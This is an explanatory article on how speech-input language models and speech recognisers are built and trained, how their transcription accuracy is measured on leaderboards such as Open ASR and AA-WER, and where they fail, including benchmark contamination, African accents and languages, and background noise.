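# Capabilities and Safety Risks of Speech-Input Language Models

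## How does a language model take in speech?

A speech-input language model accepts spoken audio directly, as well as text. A language model is a neural network that continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes which token is likely to come next, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. In a speech-input model, part of the sequence comes from a recording or a live microphone, and the answer may be text, speech or an action such as booking a restaurant. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as its voice mode and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

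A speech-input language model takes its task from an instruction in ordinary language, so one recording of a meeting can yield a transcript, a summary in another language or the date of the next appointment, depending on the request. Older technologies are narrower. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) only turns speech into written words, and speech synthesis only turns written words into sound. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) classifies models by what they predict. Its "speech-aware text" models estimate p(text | speech, text), the probability of an output text given some speech and a written instruction. Other models learn speech and text jointly and can produce both, and a few learn from sound alone.

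### From sound wave to answer

Voxtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in July 2025, is a convenient example because its design is public and ordinary. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. The paper *Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's three components: an audio encoder, an adapter and a language model.

When a user speaks, the microphone records a waveform, a list of 16,000 air-pressure readings per second. Software converts this list into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Voxtral uses 128 bands and computes a new column of the grid every 10 milliseconds.

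The audio encoder turns the grid into a sequence of vectors, each a list of numbers describing a short stretch of sound. Its first layers halve the number of time steps. The remaining layers use self-attention, an operation that adjusts each vector using all the others, including later ones. The encoder processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, and for longer recordings the system joins the results end to end. The output has 50 vectors per second of audio.

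These vectors are too numerous for the language model and differ in form from its word vectors. The adapter, a small network, solves both problems by condensing every four encoder vectors into one of the right width. Each resulting vector covers 80 milliseconds of sound and takes up one position in the language model's context, the material it can process at once. Written instructions enter this context as ordinary word vectors. The language model then generates its answer token by token, as it does with text. Voxtral answers in text. A model that replies in speech needs another component to convert its output into a waveform.

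The frame rates in the Voxtral paper allow a simple calculation of how much room a recording takes up.

| Stage | Per second | 30-second clip | 30-minute recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform readings | 16,000 | 480,000 | 28,800,000 |
| Spectrogram columns | 100 | 3,000 | 180,000 |
| Encoder vectors | 50 | 1,500 | 90,000 |
| Positions after the adapter | 12.5 | 375 | 22,500 |

Voxtral's context holds about 32,000 positions, and half an hour of speech would need almost three times that many without the adapter. The adapter reduces the stated maximum of 40 minutes to 30,000 positions, leaving about 2,000 for the question and the answer. Short inputs use positions less efficiently because Voxtral pads all audio to the next multiple of 30 seconds, so a five-second question takes up the same 375 positions as a full 30-second clip. Liu and colleagues tried removing the padding but kept it after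 error rates on French rose by half a percentage point.

They also tested how far the adapter can compress the audio. At 12.5 vectors per second, the model answered spoken questions slightly better than at the uncompressed 50. Halving the rate again, to 6.25, added more than a point to the French error rate. They guess that at 12.5 per second one audio vector carries about as much information as one text token, the density the language model was already trained on.

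Other developers change the components more than the overall design. *TS-OPD*, a paper from September 2026, calls the sequence of encoder, adapter and language model "widely adopted" and uses the same fourfold compression with a different language model, Qwen3-4B. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio has no trained adapter. *ALAS* (2025) describes the system as pooling neighbouring encoder vectors down to about 25 per second and passing them straight to the language model. Some designs replace the continuous vectors with discrete sound tokens from a fixed inventory, though Arora and colleagues find this mainly in models that also generate speech.

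### Whisper, the encoder most models inherited

Voxtral's encoder comes from Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. A typical academic dataset of transcribed speech then held about 1,000 hours. Radford, Kim and colleagues (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022) collected 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet, 117,000 of them in 96 languages other than English. They filtered out transcripts that looked machine-made, cut the audio into 30-second segments and trained a network to predict the text of each. The network had an encoder much like the one described above and a decoder that wrote the transcript. Transcript quality was uneven, but the variety of voices, rooms and microphones made the system usable on new recordings without further training.

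Whisper's decoder already behaved a little like a language model. Early versions inserted plausible but almost always wrong speaker names, because many web transcripts in the training data name the speaker. The researchers removed this behavior with an extra round of training. But the decoder could not follow instructions. Special markers selected the language and one of two tasks, transcription or translation into English.

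Later developers kept Whisper's encoder but replaced its decoder with a full language model. Voxtral, Qwen2-Audio and its successor Qwen2.5-Omni all use this design, as does the model in *TS-OPD*, four years after Whisper's release. Canary-Qwen instead joins a language model to an encoder from another family, FastConformer, according to *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (2026).

The Whisper encoder is poorly suited to live use because its self-attention draws on later audio, which does not yet exist while a person is still talking. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) introduces an encoder, trained from scratch, that uses only present and past audio. Every 80 milliseconds the model emits one token, either a piece of text or a placeholder indicating that there is no text to output yet. The operator can set the delay from 80 milliseconds to 2.4 seconds, and longer delays give better transcripts. At 480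 milliseconds, accuracy is close to that of Whisper, which the paper describes as the most widely deployed system for finished recordings.

### How the parts learn to work together

An encoder and a language model from different sources do not fit together on the first day. Mistral trained Voxtral in three phases.

The first phase used audio paired with transcripts, with a speech recogniser generating any that were missing. Liu and colleagues arranged the pairs in two patterns. In the repetition pattern, an audio segment precedes its own transcript, so the model learns to transcribe speech. In the continuation pattern, an audio segment precedes the text of the next segment, so the model learns to continue from speech as it would from text. A model trained only on repetition transcribed well but could barely answer spoken questions, while one trained only on continuation answered well but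 had a word error rate near 60% in transcription. An equal mixture preserved both skills. During the first pass through the data, they trained only the adapter and kept the encoder and language model fixed.

The second phase taught the model to respond to requests. For questions about a recording, Mistral's own text model wrote question-and-answer pairs from the transcript, with instructions to phrase them as if it had heard the audio. For questions that users speak aloud, the developers converted existing written examples to audio with a speech synthesiser. The model trained on this synthetic speech handled real human voices poorly, especially accented ones, and often transcribed a question instead of answering it. The developers then added real spoken questions cut from long recordings to the training data.

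The third phase was preference training, which raises the probability of answers that a judge rates higher. The developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the online variant, Voxtral generated two answers to each request, and a separate reward model ranked them. The reward model worked on text, so the developers replaced the audio with a transcript before ranking. Liu and colleagues argue that the transcript is enough to judge meaning, style and factual coherence. That is reasonable for factual questions, but this phase could not reward an answer for suiting the speaker's tone of voice, because the transcript did not record it.

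### Three designs for a spoken conversation

A model such as Voxtral takes in speech but doesn't produce it. A product that holds a spoken conversation must also produce speech and determine when to start and stop talking. There are three main ways to build such a product, and ChatGPT's voice modes have used each in turn.

The oldest design is the cascade, a chain of separate models. A recogniser transcribes the speech, a text model generates a reply, and a synthesiser converts the reply to audio. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives the average delay of ChatGPT's original cascade as 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The text model received only the words, without tone, background noise or any sign that several people were speaking, so "I'm fine" reached it in the same form whether the speaker was cheerful or crying. Transcription errors also pass to the text model, which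 has no audio to check them against. Even so, Arora and colleagues consider the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks, and a developer can swap in a better text model at any time.

With GPT-4o, announced in May 2024, OpenAI moved to a single network that takes in and produces audio, which became the basis of Advanced Voice Mode. The company reported an average response time of 320 milliseconds. Conversations still ran in fixed turns, however. A small separate program, the turn detector, used silence to guess when the user had finished, and the large model could not start work until that guess was made. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that guessing too early cuts the user off, while guessing too late makes the system sluggish.

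GPT-Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode as the default in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Audio flows in and out continuously, and many times a second the model's output determines whether it speaks, stays silent, stops speaking or calls a tool. *WavChat* (2024) reports that Moshi, a research model from 2024, already processed the user's audio and its own as two parallel streams, with a delay of about 200 milliseconds in practice. A full-duplex system does not have to do everything in a single network. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) distinguishes systems that learn conversational timing as part of speech generation from systems that add a dedicated mechanism for taking turns.

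A model that must keep pace with live speech has little time for hard problems. GPT-Live therefore hands searches and difficult questions to a more capable model, at launch GPT-5.5, and keeps talking in the meantime. Developers who build on GPT-Live can choose the second model, which OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes as a text model. Delegated tasks therefore bring back part of the cascade, and anything the speaker's voice conveyed besides words reaches the second model only if the voice model puts it into writing.

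OpenAI published no delay figures for GPT-Live. The delays in the table come from *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) by Agora, a company that sells network services for voice applications. The day after the launch, Agora tested all three modes by playing recorded English sentences to an iPhone through an artificial mouth, 30 times per condition.

| Design | ChatGPT version | What reaches the answering model | Delay to first sound |
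|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Standard Voice Mode | Written words | about 5 s |
| Single turn-based model | Advanced Voice Mode | The audio, once the turn ends | about 1.3 s |
| Full-duplex model with delegation | GPT-Live | The audio, continuously; a text model handles delegated tasks | about 1.1 s |

Agora measured a delay of 1.3 seconds for Advanced Voice Mode, four times OpenAI's figure of 320 milliseconds. Much of the difference is probably because Agora timed the whole path, including the network, the app and playback. GPT-Live, which is full-duplex, typically replied only a fifth of a second sooner than the older mode, but its delays were much more regular. One in ten replies from the older mode took more than 2.3 seconds, while GPT-Live's slow replies took only a tenth of a second longer than its usual ones. Some of this regularity arises because "let me check that" counts as a first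 sound even when the answer comes much later. Agora has a commercial interest in the subject and tested one phone in one place, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact values.

The new design involves a trade-off in handling interruptions. GPT-Live took about half a second longer than Advanced Voice Mode to fall silent when a user cut in, but it ignored background speech in all 30 trials, while Advanced Voice Mode stopped talking in 20 and the cascade in all 30. GPT-Live also made a new kind of mistake by answering people who were not addressing it, which happened in 4 of 30 ten-second periods in a noisy room. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports a related trade-off in a research model called Diffuplex. When its developers added fast-paced conversations to the training data, the model replied sooner but coped less well with speakers who paused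 in mid-thought.

Continuous speech also has to be split into messages, because the chat display and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems still work on separate messages from user and assistant. Uberti and Malkani explain that a server reconstructs these messages during the conversation from partial transcripts and timing. The wording of the newest message, and even its speaker, may change until one side has clearly held the speaking turn.

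A model may not use all the information in speech that its design lets through. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech-input models with cascades built on the same underlying language model, so that any difference had to come from the way speech entered. When sorting news items by topic, the model Ultravox and its matching cascade agreed almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also found the words of the transcript represented in the model's internal layers, although nothing required the model to write them. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed less with its cascade but was no more accurate. The cascades handled background chatter better. In judging sentiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash led the strongest cascade by 2 points in quiet conditions but trailed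 it by 5.6 when the chatter was as loud as the speaker. All the models compared are older than GPT-Live, and these tasks depend on words alone, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about claiming that a single model understands the voice merely because it receives it.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of transcription is the word error rate (WER). It compares the system's transcript with a reference transcript, normally one made by a person, and counts the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

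WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference. Take this ten-word reference:

*The nurse said the patient should not take aspirin tonight.*

Suppose a system transcribes the sentence as "A nurse said that the patient should not take aspirin tonight". It has substituted "A" for "The" and inserted "that", so S = 1, D = 0 and I = 1, and the WER is 2/10, or 20%. A second system produces "The nurse said the patient should take aspirin tonight". It has deleted only "not", so its WER is 10%, but a patient who relied on this transcript would take aspirin against the nurse's advice.

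Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight. Radford and colleagues objected that it also counts as errors differences no reader would mind, such as the spelling of contractions. They standardised the text before scoring, which cut the measured rate by up to half on several datasets. This removes harmless errors from the count, but the remaining errors still have equal weight, however harmful they are.

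Dropped words like these matter in practice. In Billa's sentiment test, two thirds of the errors that Ultravox shared with its cascade involved a faulty transcript, and Billa points out that losing a single negation can reverse the result. Such cases are hard to see in a WER averaged over thousands of sentences, because a WER of 2% means that one word in fifty is wrong but doesn't show which one. A model that answers speech directly may produce no transcript to inspect, so a missing "not" would show only in its answer.

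## How accurately do these models transcribe speech?

On English speech, the best systems of 2026 get about one word in twenty wrong on one well-known benchmark and about one in fifty on another. Much of that difference comes from the benchmarks themselves. Scribe v2, a commercial recogniser from ElevenLabs, has a word error rate (WER) of 5.83% on the harder benchmark and 2.2% on the easier one. A WER therefore means little unless the reader knows which recordings and reference transcripts were used to measure it.

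### The Open ASR Leaderboard

The one-in-twenty figure comes from the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by the AI company Hugging Face. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and gives results as of 27 March 2026, when the leaderboard covered 12 datasets and 86 systems, 74 of them open, from 26 organisations. Developers submit a script along with their own results, and the maintainers rerun the script before publishing a score.

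The leaderboard has three tracks. The short English track uses clips of up to 30 seconds from eight test sets, which include meetings, earnings calls, TED talks, podcasts, European Parliament speeches and audiobooks. The multilingual track uses read-aloud speech in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The third track uses longer English recordings, such as whole earnings calls and interviews. A system's score on a track is the unweighted average of its WERs on the datasets, so three hours of TED talks count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings.

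Before scoring, software normalises the model's transcript and the reference transcript, much as Whisper's developers did. It converts text to lower case, removes punctuation and fillers such as "um", changes "zero" to "0", and uses one spelling where British and American usage differ.

The table gives WERs from March 2026, in per cent. A dash means that the paper's selection has no figure for that model.

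| Model | Decoder | Short English | Five other languages | Long English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Dedicated | 5.42 | 3.83 | 9.73 |
| Granite Speech 4.0 1B (IBM) | Language model | 5.52 | – | – |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B (NVIDIA) | Language model | 5.63 | – | 11.2 |
| Qwen3 ASR 1.7B (Alibaba) | Language model | 5.76 | 5.11 | – |
| Scribe v2 (ElevenLabs) | Undisclosed | 5.83 | 2.67 | 7.32 |
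| Universal 3 Pro (AssemblyAI) | Undisclosed | 6.21 | 3.23 | 8.34 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 (NVIDIA) | Dedicated | 6.32 | 4.81 | 10.7 |
| Voxtral Small 24B (Mistral) | Language model | 6.62 | 3.70 | – |
| Whisper Large v3 (OpenAI) | Dedicated | 7.44 | 4.81 | 11.2 |

The top of the short English track has changed since then. In Codesota's *Word error rate, ranked*, IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B leads the 22 May snapshot with 5.33%. The model card for a newer open model, Edge0's *ARK-ASR-3B*, reports 5.04% and calls this the best result on the track. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the ARK-ASR-3B average covers seven datasets and leaves out the TED talks, which are easy to transcribe. In the tests reported in *Voxtral Realtime*, Whisper's WER on the talks was 3.83%, less than half its average over ten English datasets. If ARK-ASR-3B had a WER of 3% on them, its average over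 all eight datasets would be about 4.8%, so its lead is probably larger than the published numbers suggest.

### Why the order changes between tracks

Scribe v2 ranked seventh on short English in March and first on the other two tracks, partly because models tend to lose some English accuracy when developers add languages. NVIDIA's Canary 1B covered four languages and had an English WER of 6.50%, while its second version covers 25 languages and has a WER of 7.15%. Parakeet's WER rose from 6.05% to 6.32% when NVIDIA extended it beyond English. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, which supports more than 1,600 languages, ranked only 53rd on short English, but its WER of 4.39% on the five European languages was lower than that of both Whisper Large v3 and Qwen3 ASR.

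Long recordings pose different problems. About a third of the open models on the leaderboard use Whisper's encoder, which processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, or a variant of it. Developers have to decide where to cut an hour-long call and how to join the pieces, and they do this in different ways. Long recordings also contain more repetitions and half-finished sentences, which some models transcribe and others leave out. Commercial systems hold the top four places on the long-recording track. Srivastav and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the companies may have tuned their systems for long recordings.

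Scores on the long track are also hard to compare over time. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a blog post from November 2025, gives Whisper Large v3 a WER of 6.43% on long recordings. Four months later, the same model's WER was 11.2%. RevAI Fusion, a commercial system, went from 5.04% in The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models* to 9.54%. The leaderboard grew from 11 to 12 datasets in the meantime, and adding one difficult dataset would explain both increases. The long track had four datasets in March. If three of them were there before, the WER on the fourth would have to be about 25% for Whisper and 23% for RevAI. The most likely candidate is CORAAL, a collection of spontaneous interviews with African American speakers.

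### Does a language-model decoder help?

In the same blog post, Hugging Face credited the best English results to models that join a Conformer encoder (a design that combines self-attention with convolution) to a language model, and argued that the language model's reasoning can significantly improve accuracy. Models with a language model as their decoder were still overrepresented among the top open models in March 2026. They made up six of the eight open models in the top ten of the short English track, but only about one in six open models on the whole leaderboard.

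Cohere Transcribe, the leader in March, uses a decoder built for transcription instead of a language model. The decoder is a Transformer, as language models are, but it was not first trained on large amounts of text. Four of the leaderboard's models share an encoder family, FastConformer, which makes their decoders easier to compare. Among the three with dedicated Transformer decoders, Cohere Transcribe had a word error rate of 5.42%, Canary 1B 6.50% and Canary 1B v2 7.15%. Canary Qwen, which uses a language model, had 5.63%. The spread among the three models with dedicated decoders is eight times the gap between Cohere Transcribe and Canary Qwen, so something other than the type of decoder must account for most of that spread. Training data and the number of languages are obvious candidates.

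A large language model does not guarantee a good result. Voxtral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, ranked below the second version of Parakeet, which has 0.6 billion and no language model. The two models that took the lead after March, Granite Speech 4.1 and ARK-ASR-3B, both have language-model decoders, so the design is clearly a good way to reach the top of the leaderboard. But the leaderboard cannot show how much the language model contributes to their accuracy. Measuring that would take an experiment that compares two decoders using the same encoder and training data.

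### Corrected transcripts and a different ranking

The one-in-fifty figure comes from AA-WER, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) introduced the current design in February. Half of the score comes from AA-AgentTalk, a private set of 469 recordings of participants reading out the kinds of requests people make to voice agents, such as setting up a payment plan or spelling an account number. The participants used their own phones and laptops, and about 30% of the recordings have background noise. The other half comes from two public datasets that also appear on the Open ASR Leaderboard, VoxPopuli (the parliamentary speeches) and Earnings22 (company earnings calls). Staff corrected the reference transcripts for both datasets by hand.

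Correcting the reference transcripts lowered the average model's WER by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on Earnings22. In one VoxPopuli recording, the speaker begins with "Thank you Mr President", but the original 16-word reference starts at "Mr President". A perfect transcript therefore contains two "inserted" words and gets a WER of 2/16, or 12.5%, while one that leaves out only "Thank you" gets 0%. Whisper Large v3's WER fell by more than the average, 5.1 points on VoxPopuli and 6.4 on Earnings22, so the faulty references had overstated its errors more than those of most other models. Artificial Analysis dropped a third dataset, a set of meeting recordings, because correcting its transcripts would have required too many judgment calls.

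Any reference transcript still depends on some judgments about what to include. Artificial Analysis kept repeated words ("the the") if the speaker said them, removed fragments of words, and left speakers' grammatical mistakes uncorrected. A model that corrects grammar loses points under these rules, even if a reader would prefer its transcript.

Normalisation rules can also change scores. If the reference has an account number as "1405 553 272" and the model writes "1405553272", a simple word comparison counts one substitution and two deletions, even though the transcription is correct. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's software treats the two forms as equal, along with pairs such as "7:00pm" and "7pm". It still penalises a model for dropping a leading zero or the dollar sign in "$50", because these omissions change the meaning. Updates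 in April and May 2026 added more accepted variants but did not change the recordings. Voxtral Small's score has since gone from 3.0% to 2.8%, presumably because of these updates.

In February, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest word error rate on Artificial Analysis' benchmark at 2.3%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 2.9%. Gemini is a general speech-input language model that Google did not train specifically for transcription, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed specialised products with lower error rates than either: Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview at 1.7%, ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 at 1.9% and Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 at 2.0%.

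Several models appear on both benchmarks, and their order is very different. The table again gives WERs in per cent.

| Model | Open ASR, short English (March 2026) | AA-WER (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42 | 4.6 |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63 | 4.3 |
| Scribe v2 | 5.83 | 2.2 |
| Universal 3 Pro | 6.21 | 3.1 |
| Voxtral Small | 6.62 | 2.8 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.44 | 4.1 to 10.1, depending on the host |

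Cohere Transcribe ranked first on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March, but it scores worse than Whisper Large v3 on Artificial Analysis's benchmark, AA-WER, when the company fal.ai runs Whisper. Whisper's word error rate (WER) is 10.1% when another company, Replicate, runs the same model. Artificial Analysis tests each service as a customer would use it, so a score also reflects the host's settings, such as how it splits long calls. AA-WER covers only about eight hours of audio, and the private half consists of people reading from a script, which is easier to transcribe than unplanned speech.

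### When models fit the test

Anyone can download the public test sets, and a developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out this contamination, but they check for models that do suspiciously better on one dataset than on the others. Each track also includes a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, which should discourage companies from training on it. On the short English track, that dataset is the TED talks, which are missing from ARK-ASR-3B's average.

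The training text of language-model decoders may also contain the test transcripts. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found evidence of this but only a relatively small effect on WER. The study, from the voice-AI company Hume AI, looked for a wider problem by testing 11 open models on cases where the recording alone could not justify the reference transcript.

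The main test used a list of errors in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts, compiled from places where four independent models all disagreed with the reference in the same way. Human annotations confirmed 93% of these errors. About 40% of the clips contained at least one. An accurate model should rarely reproduce them, but the six models with the best VoxPopuli scores, including Cohere Transcribe and Canary Qwen, reproduced between 18% and 30%. No model with a word error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced over 10%.

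In another test, the researchers replaced spoken numbers with silence. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the top models wrote the exact missing number about 40% of the time. Context reveals some numbers, but several models filled in the right number less often on new recordings by readers who had only just begun to publish audiobooks. A third test used words that can be spelled two ways, such as "Mr" in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts and "Mister" in LibriSpeech's. Six of the 11 models matched the dataset's spelling more often than expected by chance.

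The models seem to take their cue from the sound of the recordings. In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird tested 11 models on the "Thank you, Mr President" clip in several voices. Six models dropped the "Thank you" from the original recording, and five dropped it from a synthetic copy of the same speaker's voice. Only one dropped it when the voice was a copy of a parliamentary speaker recorded after the models' training, and none did with a generic synthetic voice. The models can therefore transcribe the phrase, but leave it out mainly when the audio resembles the benchmark.

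It is unclear how they came to do so. In the Hugging Face version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set, but the high-scoring models reproduced no more errors for those speakers than for the rest. The models may have memorised test data, or developers may train many versions of a model and release the one with the best benchmark score.

The effect on scores is small but could change the ranking. The flagged errors affect roughly 3% of the words in VoxPopuli. A model that reproduces 30% of them instead of 5% gains about three quarters of a point on that dataset and about a tenth of a point on the average across all eight datasets. In March, a tenth of a point separated first place from third. Models may also gain by reproducing errors in other datasets, so this is a rough estimate for one source of error, not the total.

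Hugging Face has responded by adding private data to its leaderboard. Its *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes about 30 hours of scripted and conversational English recordings in several accents, from two data vendors, Appen and DataoceanAI. Developers see only averages over groups of these recordings, so they cannot tune a model to one part. However, the vendors also sell speech data for training, and a customer's model could benefit from similar material. Partly for that reason, the default ranking still uses only the public datasets. The leaderboard also has a new tab showing how often each model reproduces VoxPopuli's errors.

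LibriSpeech has become too easy. On its "clean" half, ARK-ASR-3B has a WER of 1.03%, and Whisper, first released in 2022, is below 2%. Codesota puts human transcribers at 2–4% on clean read speech but cites no study. When error rates are this low, a few odd spellings or errors in the reference transcripts can decide the ranking. Harder recordings still separate models. The small version of ARK-ASR trails the large one by half a point on clean LibriSpeech and by 1.2 points on meetings. The two halves of LibriSpeech make up a quarter of the short English average, which makes the leading models look more alike than they are on everyday speech.

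### Transcribing while someone speaks

All of these scores come from tests in which the model can process a finished recording. A live system has to commit to words while the speaker is still talking. When it has received only the sound "for", the speaker may be partway through saying "forty".

*Voxtral Realtime* measures how much accuracy improves as the delay increases. The table compares the model with two others that receive the whole recording before transcribing it. The figures are average WERs in per cent. The last column covers 13 languages, with errors counted in characters for Chinese and Japanese.

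| Model and delay | Short English | Long English | FLEURS (13 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Realtime, 240 ms | 9.95 | 9.29 | 10.80 |
| Voxtral Realtime, 480 ms | 8.47 | 7.73 | 8.72 |
| Voxtral Realtime, 960 ms | 7.94 | 7.13 | 7.70 |
| Voxtral Realtime, 2,400 ms | 7.72 | 6.93 | 6.73 |
| Whisper, whole recording | 8.39 | 7.97 | 8.23 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2, whole recording | 7.27 | 7.11 | 5.90 |

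Increasing the delay from 240 to 480 milliseconds lowers the WER on short English by 1.5 points, and adding another two seconds lowers it by only half as much. A longer delay helps more with difficult audio. Between the shortest and longest delays in the table, the WER falls by 0.7 points on clean audiobooks and by almost six points, from 18.07% to 12.18%, on CHiME-4, a dataset of noisy recordings. A fixed delay that is long enough for a quiet office may therefore be too short for a noisy street.

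For a voice agent, the delay that matters is the wait after the user stops talking. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a benchmark for this, using the same recordings as AA-WER. Cartesia's Ink-2 was the most accurate, with a WER of 3.59% and a final transcript 0.21 seconds after speech ended. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime followed with 3.64% after 0.14 seconds. The fastest system, Deepgram's Flux, took 0.02 seconds but had a WER of 7.36%. The ordinary version of Scribe v2, which transcribes finished recordings, had a WER of 2.3% in February, so the realtime version made a little over one more error per hundred words.

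Live systems also send provisional text, which they may still revise. For most models Artificial Analysis tested, the first provisional transcript after speech ended was about as accurate as the final one. Mistral's live Voxtral model was the main exception, with a word error rate of 9.6% in the provisional text and 5.3% in the final version. An agent that acts on Voxtral's provisional text replies sooner, but it works from a transcript with almost twice as many errors.

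## Where does transcription fail, and for whom?

Whisper Large v3 gets about one word in fifty wrong on clean English audiobooks, but about one in four on a collection of English speech in African accents. A leaderboard average hides differences this large. Some errors are also much harder to notice than a garbled word.

### African accents and languages

Both figures come from *AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 63 hours of English in 108 African accents and 81.5 hours of speech in 20 languages spoken in Africa, including French and Arabic. It compares dedicated recognisers with speech-input language models. The table gives English word error rates (WERs) in per cent. AfriSpeech-200 contains clinical and general material, and the parliamentary recordings come from Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

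| Model | Type | LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | AfriSpeech-200 | African parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v3 | Dedicated | 2.0 | 26.5 | 19.3 |
| Parakeet | Dedicated | 1.4 | 35.0 | 21.9 |
| Canary | Dedicated | 1.5 | 38.0 | 27.4 |
| Gemini | Language model | 3.0 | 28.1 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o audio | Language model | 5.3 | 36.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Language model | 1.6 | 49.6 | 57.4 |

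Qwen2.5-Omni does better than Whisper on audiobooks but makes three times as many errors on the parliamentary recordings. Gemini stays close to Whisper throughout. Accent is only part of the explanation, because AfriSpeech-200 includes medical vocabulary and the parliamentary recordings contain noise and overlapping speakers. An earlier benchmark, *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and Awobade, 2025), described language models as more robust to accents but weaker on specialist names. In AfriVox, Gemini shows that robustness but the other two do not.

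Errors are far more frequent in African languages. WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors, and GPT-4o audio exceeded 100% in 14 of the 20 languages. The table shows five of them, in per cent. A dash means the benchmark has no result.

| Language | Sahara-v2 (dedicated) | Omnilingual ASR 7B (dedicated) | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o audio | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
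| Swahili | 11.5 | 17.4 | 15.8 | 74.0 | 62.8 |
| Yoruba | 17.7 | 32.0 | 27.4 | 101.1 | 93.8 |
| Kinyarwanda | 10.5 | 26.6 | 40.4 | 135.8 | – |
| Shona | 29.3 | 20.3 | 70.6 | 90.5 | 110.4 |
| Sesotho | 19.8 | 64.3 | 161.4 | 158.2 | – |

Awobade and colleagues conclude that dedicated recognisers remain preferable for exact transcripts. Much of the evidence for this comes from Sahara-v2, which had the lowest WER in 12 of the 20 languages and is made by Intron, the lead authors' own company. Without Sahara-v2, the results are more even. Gemini 3 Flash had a lower WER than Omnilingual ASR in 11 languages and a higher one in nine. The language models were clearly better at translating speech into English, with Gemini 2.0 Flash getting the best or joint best score in 17 languages.

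A follow-up with unscripted speech gives a similar result. In *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), the average WER over 14 languages was 23.8% for Sahara-v2, 32.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 32.2% for Omnilingual ASR. Gemini's average is therefore level with that of the largest Omnilingual model, although the paper describes Gemini as consistently behind the dedicated recognisers. To find faulty recordings, the team listened to those on which its best model had made unusually many errors, and removed about a tenth of the material. This may have favoured Sahara-v2. Even so, its eight-point lead suggests that training on speech from the region matters more than the type of decoder.

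### Background talk and dialects

Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven live transcription systems in October and November 2026. They work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recogniser. One test used audiobook sentences from 100 speakers, replayed in a room and recorded by a distant microphone. WERs on the original recordings were 2.1% to 4.6%. With several people talking in the background, they ranged from 38.7% for Zoom Scribe to 94.9% for Deepgram's Nova-3, and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had 85.1%. Most of these errors were missing words. The systems left out the background talk, but also much of what the main speaker said. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 recordings.

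Noise may also widen the gaps between accents. Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026), in *You Have a Face for Radio*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 English recordings for each of three accents. In the original recordings, the word error rate (WER) was 6.7% for US speakers, 7.2% for Indian speakers and 8.8% for UK speakers. With added background talk, it rose to 27.3%, 43.1% and 34.3% respectively. The samples are small and the recordings vary in quality, so the order of the accents could be due to chance. In a more controlled test, the researchers paired the same noisy, Indian-accented recordings with videos of different lip-synced faces, and Gemini's WER was 2.7 points higher with the faces of Asian men than with those of White men.

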